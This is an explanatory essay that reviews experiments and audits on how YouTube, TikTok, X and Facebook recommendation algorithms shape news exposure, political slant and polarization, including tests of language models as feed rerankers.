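Unlike bots that either follow recommendations or ignore them, people do some of each. In *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) changed real users' feeds from outside the platform to see how they would respond. Between November 2022 and January 2023, 2,142 American adults who used YouTube at least weekly agreed to install a browser extension for four weeks, and 1,188 of them watched enough videos to be included in the analysis.

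During the second and third weeks, the extension secretly played a news video in a background tab every ten minutes for one randomly chosen group. Of every four videos, one came from a left-leaning channel, two from the centre and one from the right. YouTube recorded the videos in the participants' viewing history. A second group saw a banner explaining why news matters, with a button that led to YouTube's news section. A control group used YouTube as normal.

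In the first week, news made up 7.9% of recommendations and 4.5% of viewing in the group with background videos. During the two weeks of nudging, these shares rose to 16.4% and 18.7%, while in the control group they were 7.7% and 3.6%. The banner had no detectable effect. Most people who saw it already agreed that following the news was important, and only 12.7% clicked the button. A person who says they value news may therefore watch very little of it until the app recommends it.

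Yu and colleagues also estimated the strength of each half of the loop, by using one day's recommendations to predict the next day's viewing and one day's viewing to predict the next day's recommendations. A one-point rise in the percentage share of news in recommendations went with a 0.16-point rise in its share of viewing. A one-point rise in its share of viewing went with only a 0.02-point rise in its share of recommendations. On these figures, ten extra points of news recommendations lead to 1.6 extra points of news viewing the next day and only 0.03 extra points of news recommendations the day after, which is far too little for the effect to grow with each cycle.

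But the figure of 0.02 probably understates how strongly YouTube responds to viewing. The extension recorded about 52 recommended videos for every video watched, so a day's viewing is a small and noisy sample, and noise in a predictor makes its effect look weaker. The experiment also points to a stronger response, since the extension doubled the share of news in people's recommendations just by adding a news video to their histories every ten minutes for two weeks. A day of ordinary news viewing may still have little effect on recommendations.

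The political slant of the videos supports both preference sorting and an effect of the recommender. On a scale where positive scores are conservative, the news and political videos that YouTube recommended to very conservative users averaged 0.35 before the nudge, and the ones they watched averaged 0.59. These users were choosing the more conservative videos from what YouTube offered, as preference sorting predicts. After the nudge, the average fell to 0.24 for recommended videos and 0.46 for watched videos. Their viewing was still more conservative than their recommendations, but both had become less conservative. These later averages are less certain because fewer people were active in the final week.

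The extra news did not change people's answers to a survey about their political attitudes, and the nudge did not lead them to watch more political videos from channels other than news channels. So even a large change in what people see may be limited to one kind of content.

### How TikTok treats different topics

The YouTube studies average over many topics, and a recommender may treat some very differently from others. Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, tested this with a sock-puppet audit, in which automated accounts imitate users and record the platform's recommendations. They ran 68 accounts through American servers, 64 in September 2025 and four in January 2026.

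Each of the 64 accounts simulated a user interested in cooking and in one side of a polarising topic (flat-earth theory, vaccination, climate change or US politics). The accounts first searched for videos that matched these interests and watched them. Then they spent up to an hour a day for 15 days on TikTok's For You feed. A language model, GPT-4.1, used each video's description and audio transcript to judge whether it matched the account's interests. If it did, the account watched the video to the end, liked it and bookmarked it. If not, the account moved on after a second or two.

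Pecher and colleagues separated three kinds of drift, each a gradual change in the make-up of the feed:

- Preference-aligned drift is a change in the share of videos that match any of the account's interests.
- Polarisation-topic drift is a change in the balance between the polarising topic and cooking.
- Polarisation-stance drift is a change in the balance between the two sides of the polarising topic.

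Half of the 64 accounts began by watching 25 cooking videos and 25 on their polarising topic. Videos on these two subjects soon made up about 70% of their feeds, but almost all of them were about cooking. Watching another 25 videos on the polarising topic after three days made little difference. Someone with an all-cooking feed like Ruth's could therefore have shown as much interest in politics as in cooking.

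The other half began with only the polarising topic but also watched cooking videos that appeared later. Their feeds depended heavily on the topic.

| Topic | Videos on the topic shown to eight accounts in 15 days | What happened to the feed |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 | Cooking took over, with almost no videos on the topic |
| Vaccination | 126 | A few videos on the topic at first, then mostly cooking |
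| Flat-earth theory | 735 | The topic grew at first, then cooking overtook it after five days |
| US politics | 5,117 | Politics rose to 60–80% of the feed and stayed there |

TikTok might show less of a topic because few people post about it. Pecher and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, because the leading hashtags for vaccines and US politics are about equally popular. But hashtag counts are a rough guide, since they include old videos and videos that TikTok has decided not to recommend.

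Accounts used to seek out debunkings of flat-earth theory got only about eight videos each on the topic, so nearly all of the 735 went to pro-flat-earth accounts, which TikTok was slow to move on to cooking. The low totals therefore don't show that TikTok was holding back misinformation.

On US politics, accounts mostly saw their own side, and this balance stayed stable over the 15 days, so personalisation was strong but there was no runaway feedback loop. The four accounts from January 2026 instead watched and liked videos from both sides. Their feeds were about 85% left-leaning at the start and rose slightly to about 90%.

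A 90/10 split scores 0.47 bits, the same as Dan's feed. That split was broader than the 95/5 Dan would have chosen, but narrower for accounts that would have watched an even mix. It is less clear whether TikTok's ranking caused the narrowing, since events in the US that month may have led people to post and watch more left-leaning videos. Earlier audits, from around the 2024 election, had found that TikTok favoured right-leaning content.

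The accounts were new, and there were only four for each combination of topic, side and starting history. They also signalled their preferences unusually clearly, by liking and bookmarking every wanted video. Someone who watches half of an angry video and then closes the app gives TikTok much less information about their preferences.

### When the feed disagrees with its user

X's feed can also depart from people's preferences by showing them posts they react to but don't agree with. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied 715 American users. According to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the participants filled in a survey about 19 basic values, from humility to hedonism. The researchers then scored the posts in each person's feeds for the same values. They compared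 the Following feed, which contains posts from accounts the person follows, with the For You feed, which X's algorithm selects.

X's For You feed was more likely to amplify posts at odds with a person's values than posts in line with them. According to the researchers, this happens because people often reply to posts that anger them, and the algorithm treats a reply as a sign of interest. This explanation is plausible because X's scoring formula gives replies far more weight than likes.

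*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* had earlier found a similar mismatch in users' direct answers, when the platform was still called Twitter. In data from February 2023, users only slightly preferred the tweets the engagement-based algorithm picked over the most recent ones, and they preferred the algorithm's choices less when the tweets were political. Yet Twitter's internal tests had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site.

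"What users would choose" can therefore mean what they click on and reply to, which the algorithm serves well, or what they say they want, which it serves badly. A study would find that X had added very little if the baseline was clicks, but a lot if the baseline was stated values.

It is unclear from the values study how much the effect is tailored to each user. In an article that Stuff republished, the researchers report that the algorithm was most likely to amplify posts about upholding tradition, following rules or keeping society safe. If X boosted such posts for everyone, people who care less about those values would get a feed that clashed with their own, even if the algorithm had learned nothing about what angers them individually. A general boost might also help explain why the effect was stronger for Democrats, as reported in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts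 Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). To separate a general boost from a personal one, researchers could check whether two people who follow the same accounts but react to different posts are shown different kinds of provocative posts.

The Following feed doesn't purely reflect users' choices either. In the seven-week experiment on X, the algorithm had led people to follow new accounts, so the baseline may already include some of its earlier influence. The effect may also have shrunk since the data were collected. X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, said that after the findings came out, the company cut recommendations of rage-inducing posts roughly tenfold, according to *斯坦福大学研究* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

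Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) let people choose how much weight each value got in ranking their feeds. In experiments with 141 and 250 participants, the resulting feeds differed substantially from engagement-based ones. But such feeds could also be narrower. Epstein warns that they might do little more than echo a person's own tastes. Removing the posts that provoke Dan, for example, could also remove most of the liberals he hears from.

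### Language models as recommenders

Platforms could also ask a language model to order a feed. In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tested how this would affect recommendations of political videos on YouTube. They used viewing histories from October 2021 to December 2022 and the sidebar recommendations that bots had recorded while replaying those histories. In each test, a model received summaries of ten videos a person had watched in a row and the 30 videos YouTube then recommended, and reordered the 30 to suit that person. The main results cover people with right-leaning histories and three models: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.8.

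The measure of one-sidedness was the chance that a video sharing the person's political lean would rank above one that did not. This chance was 50% in YouTube's own order, which favoured neither kind, and between 59% and 71% when the language models ranked the videos. The political entropy of the top ten videos was 1.51 in YouTube's order, and the models reduced it by 0.17 to 0.26.

A simpler method than a language model would have this effect too. Ranking videos by how closely their text resembles what the person has watched raised the chance to 69% and lowered entropy by 0.22. People on different sides of politics use different words, so matching a person's history tends to match their politics too, even if nobody asks for that.

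Two of the models also made conspiratorial or extreme videos more prominent. Under YouTube's order, such a video had a 48% chance of ranking above an ordinary one. The chance rose to 61% with GPT-4o-mini and 62% with Qwen3.8, but stayed about the same with GPT-5.6 Sol. When Ghasemian and colleagues told the models to broaden the range of topics and views and to demote conspiratorial or extreme content, the chance fell to 43% with GPT-4o-mini, 29% with Qwen3.8 and 24% with GPT-5.6 Sol, and political variety returned to roughly YouTube's level. The models' rankings lost most of their gain in relevance over YouTube's order, but were still at least as relevant.

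Another test measured whether the models gave more weight to a video's subject or its political side. A model might be given a history of strongly conservative videos about abortion, then have to rank liberal videos about abortion against conservative videos about other subjects. On abortion and immigration, the models ranked videos on the same subject higher, even though those videos took the opposing side. On elections, they tended to rank videos from the person's own side higher. Elections overlap with many other subjects, so they are a less distinct topic to match. A reranker could therefore broaden Dan's exposure on immigration and narrow it on elections with the same instructions.

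YouTube's 50% result applies only to how it ordered the 30 videos, not to how it picked them. The recommendations Yu and colleagues recorded leaned towards each user's side, so the pool may have been one-sided before YouTube ordered it. The labels for conspiratorial or extreme content are also rough, since human reviewers agreed with the software on only 62% of the videos it flagged. Nobody watched the reordered lists, so if a model put ten conservative videos at the top of Dan's sidebar, we don't know whether he might click on all of them or lose interest after two.

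### Why bots cannot show a change of mind

Because programmers set a bot's tastes, Hosseinmardi and colleagues could not use bots to test whether recommendations change what people want to watch. Far-right videos might have no effect on people, or each one might make people slightly keener to watch the next. If the researchers replayed the same histories in both cases, YouTube would receive the same signals and return the same recommendations, so the bots' results would be identical.

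The subtraction used to isolate preference can even hide such a change, much as the Netflix decomposition could. If YouTube's recommendations in 2021 made Dan more partisan, the control bot copies his more partisan viewing, and the method counts the gap between that bot and the others as his own preference.

Accounts run by language models are more lifelike, but they don't solve this problem. In the TikTok audit, GPT-4.1 worked from the same description of its user on the last day as on the first, so watching flat-earth videos could not change its opinions. A programmer could let an account's opinions shift with what it watches, but would have to decide how far each video shifts them, which is what researchers are trying to find out.

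Bots are still the best way to test one link in the feedback loop, which is how the videos people watch affect what the platform shows them next. They can repeat the same behaviour exactly, and using them avoids the ethical problems of asking people to watch hundreds of extreme videos. But bot studies can't measure whether recommendations change what people believe or how warmly they feel towards those who vote differently.

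## Whether narrower exposure changes beliefs

To find out whether a narrow feed changes people's beliefs, researchers have to give similar people different feeds and then ask them what they think. Liu, Hu and colleagues did this in four experiments with 8,883 Americans, on a website they built to look and work like YouTube (*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, 2025).

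### Four experiments on a copy of YouTube

In the first three experiments, participants answered questions about one policy issue and came back about a week later to watch videos on it. The site showed each person a first video and then offered four more. The participant chose one, watched at least 30 seconds of it and got another four to choose from, up to five videos in total. The videos were real, and the suggestions came from YouTube's recommendations for each video, limited to those that took a clear side on the issue.

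Liu and colleagues compared a balanced feed, which offered two videos on the same side as the one just watched and two on the other, with a slanted feed, which offered three and one. Liberals and conservatives, defined by their earlier answers on the issue, always started with a video from their own side, while moderates started with a randomly chosen side. The first experiment began in June 2021 and dealt with gun control. The second and third began in April 2022 and dealt with the minimum wage, which divides Americans less neatly by party.

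Even the slanted feed was easy to escape, because it based its recommendations on the last video watched rather than on the viewer. Suppose Dan starts with a conservative video and then picks at random from the recommendations. His first choice is conservative with probability 3/4. His second is conservative with probability 3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 5/8, because after a liberal choice the next recommendations are mostly liberal. By his fourth choice, the probability is 17/32, just over half. The average over the four choices is about 62%, compared with 50% in a balanced feed.

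Random picking would therefore produce a difference of 12 percentage points between the two feeds. The share of own-side videos that people chose rose by 12 points among conservatives and 6 among liberals. Whichever feed they had, people also mildly preferred their own side, choosing its videos 4 to 5 points more often than they would have at random. With the slanted feed, moderates watched for 7.3 minutes longer after a liberal first video in one experiment and 4.9 minutes less after a conservative one in another, perhaps because the moderates in these samples leaned liberal.

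Attitudes changed much less. Liu and colleagues scored each person's policy views from 0, the most liberal, to 1, the most conservative. The questions, listed in an earlier version of the paper, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), included whether to ban assault weapons and what the minimum wage should be. In most comparisons, the slanted feed had no detectable effect on policy views, trust in the media or feelings about the other party. The two exceptions for policy views came from the third experiment, where the slanted feed left conservatives 0.03 points more conservative than the balanced feed did, and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 points more conservative.

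Among conservatives in the gun-control experiment, the 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably consistent with the data) had an upper limit of 0.04. An effect of that size would be like 16% of them moving one step to the right on every five-answer question, where each step is worth 0.25 (0.16 × 0.25 = 0.04).

An experiment can also find no effect because its videos are unpersuasive. The randomly assigned first video helps test for this. Among moderates given the slanted feed, those who started with a conservative video ended up with slightly more conservative views than those who started with a liberal one, so the videos could change people's views within a single session. With the balanced feed, this difference was too small to detect.

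The fourth experiment, in May 2024, tested the idea that recommendations lead people to ever more extreme videos. Liu and colleagues had found no such trend in YouTube's real recommendations, where extreme videos led to slightly milder ones, so they built their own sequences of videos about the minimum wage. Some sequences became more extreme and others stayed at the same level. The 1,032 participants could not choose what to watch. Moderates moved towards whichever side they saw, but the increase in extremity had no detectable effect on anyone's policy views.

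### What a single session can miss

The first three experiments each had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of 0.02 to 0.04 on the policy scale, depending on the experiment. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out effects on a small, highly susceptible group, or effects that take months or years to appear. They also had trouble finding enough people for such long studies, and warn that it may never be possible to identify smaller effects under controlled conditions.

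The arithmetic supports that warning, because detecting an effect a tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many people. An experiment would need hundreds of thousands of participants to detect an effect of 0.002.

Yet an effect of 0.002 could matter. Suppose each session makes Dan 0.002 more conservative. If none of that change fades, 100 sessions move him by 0.2, a fifth of the whole scale. If he loses a tenth of the accumulated change between sessions, the total levels off at 0.02, however long he keeps watching. A survey taken straight after one session can't show which of these will happen, because it can't detect a change this small and doesn't measure how quickly the change fades.

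Still, people watched for 23 minutes on average, which is long for an experiment on persuasion. Liu and colleagues reviewed ten years of comparable studies in *PNAS* and found a median exposure of 101 seconds, and many exposures of that length do change attitudes. Their results are therefore good evidence against a large immediate effect of a more one-sided feed. They are weaker evidence about YouTube's personalised recommendations, because the copied site gave the same kind of suggestions to everyone who watched a given video, whatever they had watched in previous months.

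### Three months with fewer like-minded posts

If small effects build up, a longer experiment has a better chance of finding them. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) changed people's feeds for three months around the 2020 US election, from 24 September to 23 December. It was one of the experiments that outside academics designed with Meta's staff.

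They first looked at what American adults saw on Facebook that summer. The median user got 50.4% of their content from friends, pages and groups on their own political side and 14.7% from the other side. About a fifth of users got more than three-quarters from their own side. Facebook's software estimated the politics of these sources, so like-minded content included non-political posts, such as holiday photographs from a relative with the same politics.

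Facebook ranked everything from like-minded sources lower for about half of 23,377 volunteers. Such sources made up 36.2% of what these people saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. Most of the freed space went to sources on neither side, which rose from 25.6% to 35.9%, while sources on the other side rose from 20.7% to 27.9%. The volunteers whose feeds were changed also became more likely to click on, like or share the like-minded posts they did see, which partly offset the change.

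The eight main measures of attitudes, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims, did not change detectably. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations on all eight, and seven of the estimates were within 0.03 of zero. They also tested 272 effects on subgroups, such as people with especially one-sided feeds, and none was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

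This result limits how much a year or two of slow accumulation could plausibly change beliefs, but only if adding like-minded posts and removing them have equal and opposite effects. Nyhan and colleagues doubt this. Years of Facebook use might have hardened someone's views, and three months of milder posts might not soften them. For ethical reasons, the experiment didn't give anyone more like-minded content than usual.

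The change in political exposure was also small. Posts about politics made up only 6.9% of what the median Facebook user saw. The average person in the control group saw 267 posts a day, so about 18 would have been political at that rate. If the change affected political and other posts equally, it removed only about three like-minded political posts a day. Television, friends and an election campaign could also have influenced these people.

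### Filtered news in Germany and the United States

*Putting ‘filter bubble’ effects to the test* (Ludwig, Müller and colleagues, 2025) produced a much larger difference in what people read. In 2022 the researchers built a news recommender and tested it on 1,786 Germans and 1,306 Americans. All the articles were about migration. Participants chose one of six articles, read it, and then chose from a new set, repeating this several times.

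A filtered version of the recommender suggested articles that people with similar politics had rated highly in an earlier survey, and articles similar to ones the participant had already picked. A balanced version took half its suggestions from the favourites of people with different politics. A control group got random articles. Left-wing Americans with the filtered version read an average of 4.5 out of a possible five articles that people with similar politics had liked, compared with 1.2 in the control group. On Liu and colleagues' site, the slanted feed changed liberals' choices by only 6 percentage points.

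The filtered version made politically moderate people's views on immigration slightly more extreme in both countries. The published effect of 0.17 points on a scale of extremity is for someone whose political leaning scores 0, but the scores run from 1 (the centre) to 6. For someone in the centre, the coefficients imply an effect of about 0.13 in Germany and 0.14 in the United States, or roughly a fifth of a standard deviation. The implied effect shrinks as people's politics get more extreme and is about zero or slightly negative at the far end. That decline was not statistically significant in either country, so the evidence that filtering affects only moderates is weaker than the evidence that it affects some people.

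The measure also records only how far someone's answers are from the midpoint, not the direction, so centrists who move left or right both count as polarised. Filtering did not detectably change affective polarisation in either country.

The balanced version reduced affective polarization among German moderates, by about 5 points on a 100-point scale for people in the centre, and seemed to increase it among Germans with extreme politics. It had no detectable effect in the United States. Exposure to both sides may not explain the German result, because left-wing and centrist participants who were offered a mixture mostly picked the articles their own side liked. They read almost as many of their peers' favourites with the balanced version as with the filtered one. Only right-wing participants read a clearly more varied selection.

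### Changing hostility as well as slant

How one-sided a feed is and how angry it is are separate questions. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested the effect of hostility directly in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024) and published the final version in *Science* in 2025.

In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans who used X installed a browser extension that could reorder their For You feeds. A language model scored each political post for eight attitudes, including animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile, and they made up 10.6% of what participants saw before the experiment changed their feeds.

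After three days with unaltered feeds, the extension changed some people's feeds for a week. In one experiment, it pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. In the other, it inserted hostile posts that matched the person's politics, which raised exposure by 23%. Each experiment had a control group whose feeds stayed unaltered.

Participants rated how warmly they felt towards the other party from 0 to 100. Those shown fewer hostile posts gave ratings 2.11 degrees warmer than the control group's (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those shown more gave ratings 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). In short surveys that appeared in the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness, while anger and sadness increased among those who saw more. Most participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, so probably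 few were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

Piccardi and colleagues compare the 2.11-degree change to about three years of change in how Americans feel about the other party. Converted the same way, the confidence interval runs from less than three months to nearly six years. The outcome also covers only half of the usual measure of affective polarization, because it leaves out how warmly people felt towards their own party.

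The two changes had similar effects, although the extension pushed down an average of 85 hostile posts per person per day and inserted only 11. This fits Nyhan and colleagues' suspicion that adding polarising material may have a larger effect than removing it, but the confidence intervals are too wide to confirm it.

| Experiment | Change in slant | Change in hostility | Duration | Change in attitudes |
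|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, first three experiments | Same-side options up from two in four to three in four | Unknown | About 23 minutes | Small shifts in policy views in the third experiment |
| Ludwig and colleagues, filtered version | Large rise in articles that political peers liked | Unknown | One session | Moderates' views on immigration slightly more extreme |
| Nyhan and colleagues | Like-minded share down from 53.7% to 36.2% | Uncivil posts down from 3.15% to 2.81% | Three months | None detected |
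| Piccardi and colleagues | Unknown in one experiment, extra own-side posts in the other | Hostile posts down 91% or up 23% | One week | Warmth towards the other party up or down by 2 to 2.5 degrees |

The Facebook experiment greatly changed the slant of people's feeds but removed only about one uncivil post a day. That may be why three months of it had no detectable effect on feelings, while a week without hostile posts had a detectable one. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain concluded from the X study that changing the ideological mix often does little, while targeting animosity has a measurable effect.

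None of these experiments varied slant and hostility separately, which makes the contrast less clear. The extra posts on X were both hostile and from the person's own side. Pushing hostile posts down also removed up to a third of the political posts from people's feeds, so participants may have felt warmer partly because they saw less politics. A better experiment would compare equal numbers of hostile and civil posts from the same side.

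The results are also closer in size than "an effect" and "no effect" suggest. If people's ratings of the other party have a standard deviation of 20 degrees, a change of 2.11 degrees is about 0.11 standard deviations. The Facebook experiment could only just rule out effects that large across all its main measures, though its estimate for affective polarization was much closer to zero. Piccardi and colleagues also ran their study in the middle of a presidential campaign and chose people who saw a fair amount of politics on X, unlike Ruth, whose feed is all cooking and has few hostile posts to remove.

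### Supplying the missing voices

Nguyen distinguishes epistemic bubbles, which leave voices out, from echo chambers, which teach people to distrust outside voices. This suggests another kind of experiment, in which researchers supply the missing voices. People who then learn something or change their minds were in an epistemic bubble, while those who hear the new voices and dismiss them were in something closer to an echo chamber.

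The Facebook experiment was a poor version of this test because most of the posts that replaced like-minded ones came from neither side. Ro'ee Levy's *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (2021) deliberately added news from the other side. In early 2018, Levy offered randomly chosen American Facebook users subscriptions to liberal or conservative news outlets, whose posts could then appear in their feeds. Over about two months, people who got news from the opposing side became less negative about the opposing party, but their opinions on political issues did not detectably change.

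Levy's participants look like people in a bubble in one respect, because the missing outlets changed how they felt. The test is ambiguous for their policy views, since they may have dismissed the outlets' arguments or may have already known them and had reasons to disagree. As Ludwig and colleagues note, Levy also found that Facebook's algorithm limited exposure to news from the opposing side, so some participants saw less from the missing outlets than their subscriptions would suggest.

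Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, got a very different result on Twitter. In October 2017 they offered to pay Democrats and Republicans to follow an automated account for a month. It posted 24 times a day, and participants did not know in advance that it would repeat messages from politicians and opinion leaders on the other side. In an account from the radio station CAI, Bail reported a "very large increase in conservative views" among Republicans. Democrats became very slightly more liberal, but the change was not statistically significant.

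Although the Republicans' reaction resembles an echo chamber, Bail and colleagues measured opinions on social policy, which doesn't show whether participants distrusted the people they heard or simply found them irritating. The source of the messages may also matter. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* notes that Levy used news outlets. Frequent messages from opposing politicians could annoy someone who would have listened to a reporter with the same politics as those politicians.

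Such reactions may also be uncommon. *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side Shows Scarce Boomerang Effects* reports another experiment, which found few of these effects. In a boomerang effect, people move further from the views they are shown, as Bail and colleagues' Republicans did. If even very partisan opposing news rarely has this effect, probably few participants in such experiments distrust outside sources so strongly that everything they hear from them reinforces their own side.

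The clearest example of a bubble comes from television. In a paper first circulated in 2022, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla reported paying regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative channel, to watch CNN during September 2020. Compared with a control group of similar Fox viewers, those paid to watch CNN learned facts that CNN had covered and Fox had not, particularly about the Covid-19 pandemic, and changed some of their opinions. They also became more likely to think that Fox would not report it if President Trump did something wrong.

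That last result concerns trust as well as knowledge, because a month of outside news weakened trust in the inside source. The viewers may therefore have been in a bubble, or in an echo chamber too weak to survive regular contact with the other side. A single survey after the experiment can't show which, because people would learn something in either case. Researchers would need to know how much the viewers trusted CNN before they first watched it.

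A test is even harder to interpret when it finds no change in people's beliefs. Suppose researchers add liberal videos to Dan's feed and a survey finds no change in his views on immigration. He may think the people in the videos are liars, as a member of an echo chamber would. He may also have scrolled past the videos, or heard the arguments years ago and rejected them for reasons he could explain. Or his views may have changed too little for the survey to detect. All four would produce the same null result, but only the first involves an echo chamber.

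People can also learn from videos without changing their views. In Liu and colleagues' fourth experiment, almost 90% of participants said the videos had taught them something new, including many whose policy views did not detectably change. They had lacked some information, but receiving it made little difference to what they thought about the minimum wage. Their answers are a lenient measure of learning, though, since people may say they learned something simply because they have just watched several videos about it.

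Ludwig and colleagues' experiments could not have detected an echo chamber, because the researchers removed author and outlet names from every article. A reader who distrusted a particular newspaper therefore could not tell which articles to dismiss. Removing the names is a sensible way to test the effect of the text alone.

These experiments also depend on volunteers. Someone who believes that CNN invents its stories may refuse to watch it for any reasonable payment, and such people are the most likely to be in an echo chamber. Broockman and Kalla's result shows that some regular Fox viewers lacked information they would accept once they heard it, but not how many of the people who would have refused to take part would accept it too.

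## Whether effects remain after the algorithm is switched off

Nyhan and colleagues cut the number of like-minded posts in people's Facebook feeds, but doubted that this would undo any effects of seeing such posts for years. Switching off a recommender may not undo its past effects either. Suppose an app suggests twenty conservative commentators to Dan and he follows them all. If he then switches to a chronological feed, the suggestions stop, but he still gets the commentators' posts. A researcher might find that he reads much the same things and holds much the same views as a similar user who kept the recommender. This wouldn't show that the recommender had never affected either of them.

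### Chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram

Andrew Guess and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind with Meta's staff and published it in 2023 as *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* In August 2020 they recruited American adults through invitations at the top of their Facebook and Instagram feeds. For three months around the election, a random group saw the newest posts first, while a control group kept the usual ranking. The researchers expected the chronological feed to reduce polarization, but also to leave people less informed about the campaign and less politically active, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023).

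The new feed changed what people saw on Facebook. The chronological figures in the last three rows are calculated from the reported percentage changes.

| Share of the Facebook feed | Ranked | Chronological |
|---|---|---|
| Sources on the user's own political side | 53.7% | 48.1% |
| Sources on the other side | 20.7% | 18.7% |
| Political content | 13.5% | about 15.6% |
| Content from untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | about 4.4% |
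| Uncivil content | 3.2% | about 1.8% |

People with the chronological feed also spent about a fifth less time on the platforms than people with the ranked feed. They spent 37% more time there each day than the average American user, while people with the ranked feed spent 73% more, according to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). Iyer reports that people with the chronological feed spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, so some of them partly replaced one recommender with another.

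After three months, the two groups did not differ detectably in affective polarization, issue polarization, political knowledge or voter turnout. The researchers, quoted in Reason's *Our News Feeds Ourselves* (2023), say their findings "rule out even modest effects" and temper expectations that ranking algorithms directly polarize individuals. But the experiment tested only the effect of removing ranking for people who already had it.

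Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic side of the project, said in a statement that they did not know why attitudes had stayed the same (*First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, UT Austin News, 2023). They suggested that three months may have been too short, that the platforms had already been around for a long time, or that people had other sources of information.

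The changes in content may also have offset each other. If uncivil and untrustworthy posts both make people more hostile, a feed with fewer uncivil posts and more untrustworthy ones could leave hostility unchanged. The control feed may not have been typical either. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues later pointed out that Meta had temporarily changed its ranking around the election to limit unreliable news.

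When one person's ranking is switched off, everyone else's feed also stays ranked. Participants with a chronological feed still saw what their friends shared, and those friends had often found it in a ranked feed. Over a longer period, ranking may also change what people write. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranking rewards some messages and that people who post learn from this which ones spread. If politicians have learned to write angrier posts this way, both groups in the experiment would have seen those posts, and comparing the groups would not reveal the effect.

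Meta's other feed experiments from 2020 share this limitation, because they also took content away. One removed all reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. This cut the political news they saw by more than half and left them knowing less about the news, but it didn't significantly affect polarization. Another reduced exposure to sources that repeatedly publish misinformation by about 70% and had no measurable effect on many outcomes, according to *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026).

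### Switching X's algorithm on as well as off

In 2023, X let users choose between its chronological Following feed and its algorithmic For You feed. Gauthier and colleagues could therefore switch the algorithm on for some people and off for others without the company's help.

Gauthier and colleagues surveyed 6,043 active American users of X, recruited through the survey company YouGov, in July 2023. The algorithmic feed was the default, and 76% were using it, while 24% had chosen the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them $2.50 to stay on it and return for a second survey about seven weeks later. Among the 4,965 people who returned, about 1,200 had been using the chronological feed before the experiment and 3,760 the algorithmic one. About 85% said they had used the assigned feed always or most of the time.

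This produced four groups, all of which were asked about policies and current events in the second survey. "Republican priorities" here means issues such as inflation, immigration and crime.

| Feed before and during the experiment | Share of priorities that were Republican ones | Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | Anti-Zelensky sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological, then chronological | 37.8% | 19.6% | 33.4% |
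| Chronological, then algorithmic | 42.5% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Algorithmic, then algorithmic | 43.3% | 23.4% | 41.0% |
| Algorithmic, then chronological | 44.3% | 22.4% | 40.2% |

The group that stayed on the chronological feed differs from the other three, which all used the algorithm before or during the experiment and resemble one another. Lock-in would produce this pattern, because the algorithm's influence would persist after people stopped using it. But the experiment randomly assigned only the feed people used while it ran. They had chosen their earlier feed themselves, so those who started on the chronological feed may differ from those who started on the algorithmic one for reasons unrelated to the algorithm.

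Switching the algorithm on moved the index that combines all the policy and news questions by 0.124 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching it off moved the index by 0.017 in the same direction, which was not statistically significant.

A significant effect and a non-significant one can still be too close to tell apart, so the two need a direct comparison. If switching the algorithm off undid what switching it on had done, the two effects would be equal and opposite, and they would add up to zero. They add up to 0.141. The published P values imply standard errors of about 0.043 and 0.023, and since the two effects come from separate sets of people, the standard error of their sum is

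$$\sqrt{0.043^2+0.023^2}\approx 0.049$$

The sum is therefore about 2.9 standard errors from zero. If the true effects were equal and opposite, a sum at least this far from zero would occur about four times in a thousand. The same calculation works for other outcomes.

| Outcome, in SD units | Switching on | Switching off | Sum (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative views on policies and news | +0.124 | +0.017 | 0.141 (0.05 to 0.24) |
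| Conservative activists among the accounts people follow | +0.185 | −0.010 | 0.175 (0.02 to 0.33) |
| Engagement with X | +0.140 | −0.055 | 0.085 (−0.04 to 0.21) |

The effects of switching the algorithm on and off are clearly asymmetric for views and followed accounts, but not for engagement, where they could be equal and opposite. That makes sense if people use X more only while the feed is more entertaining.

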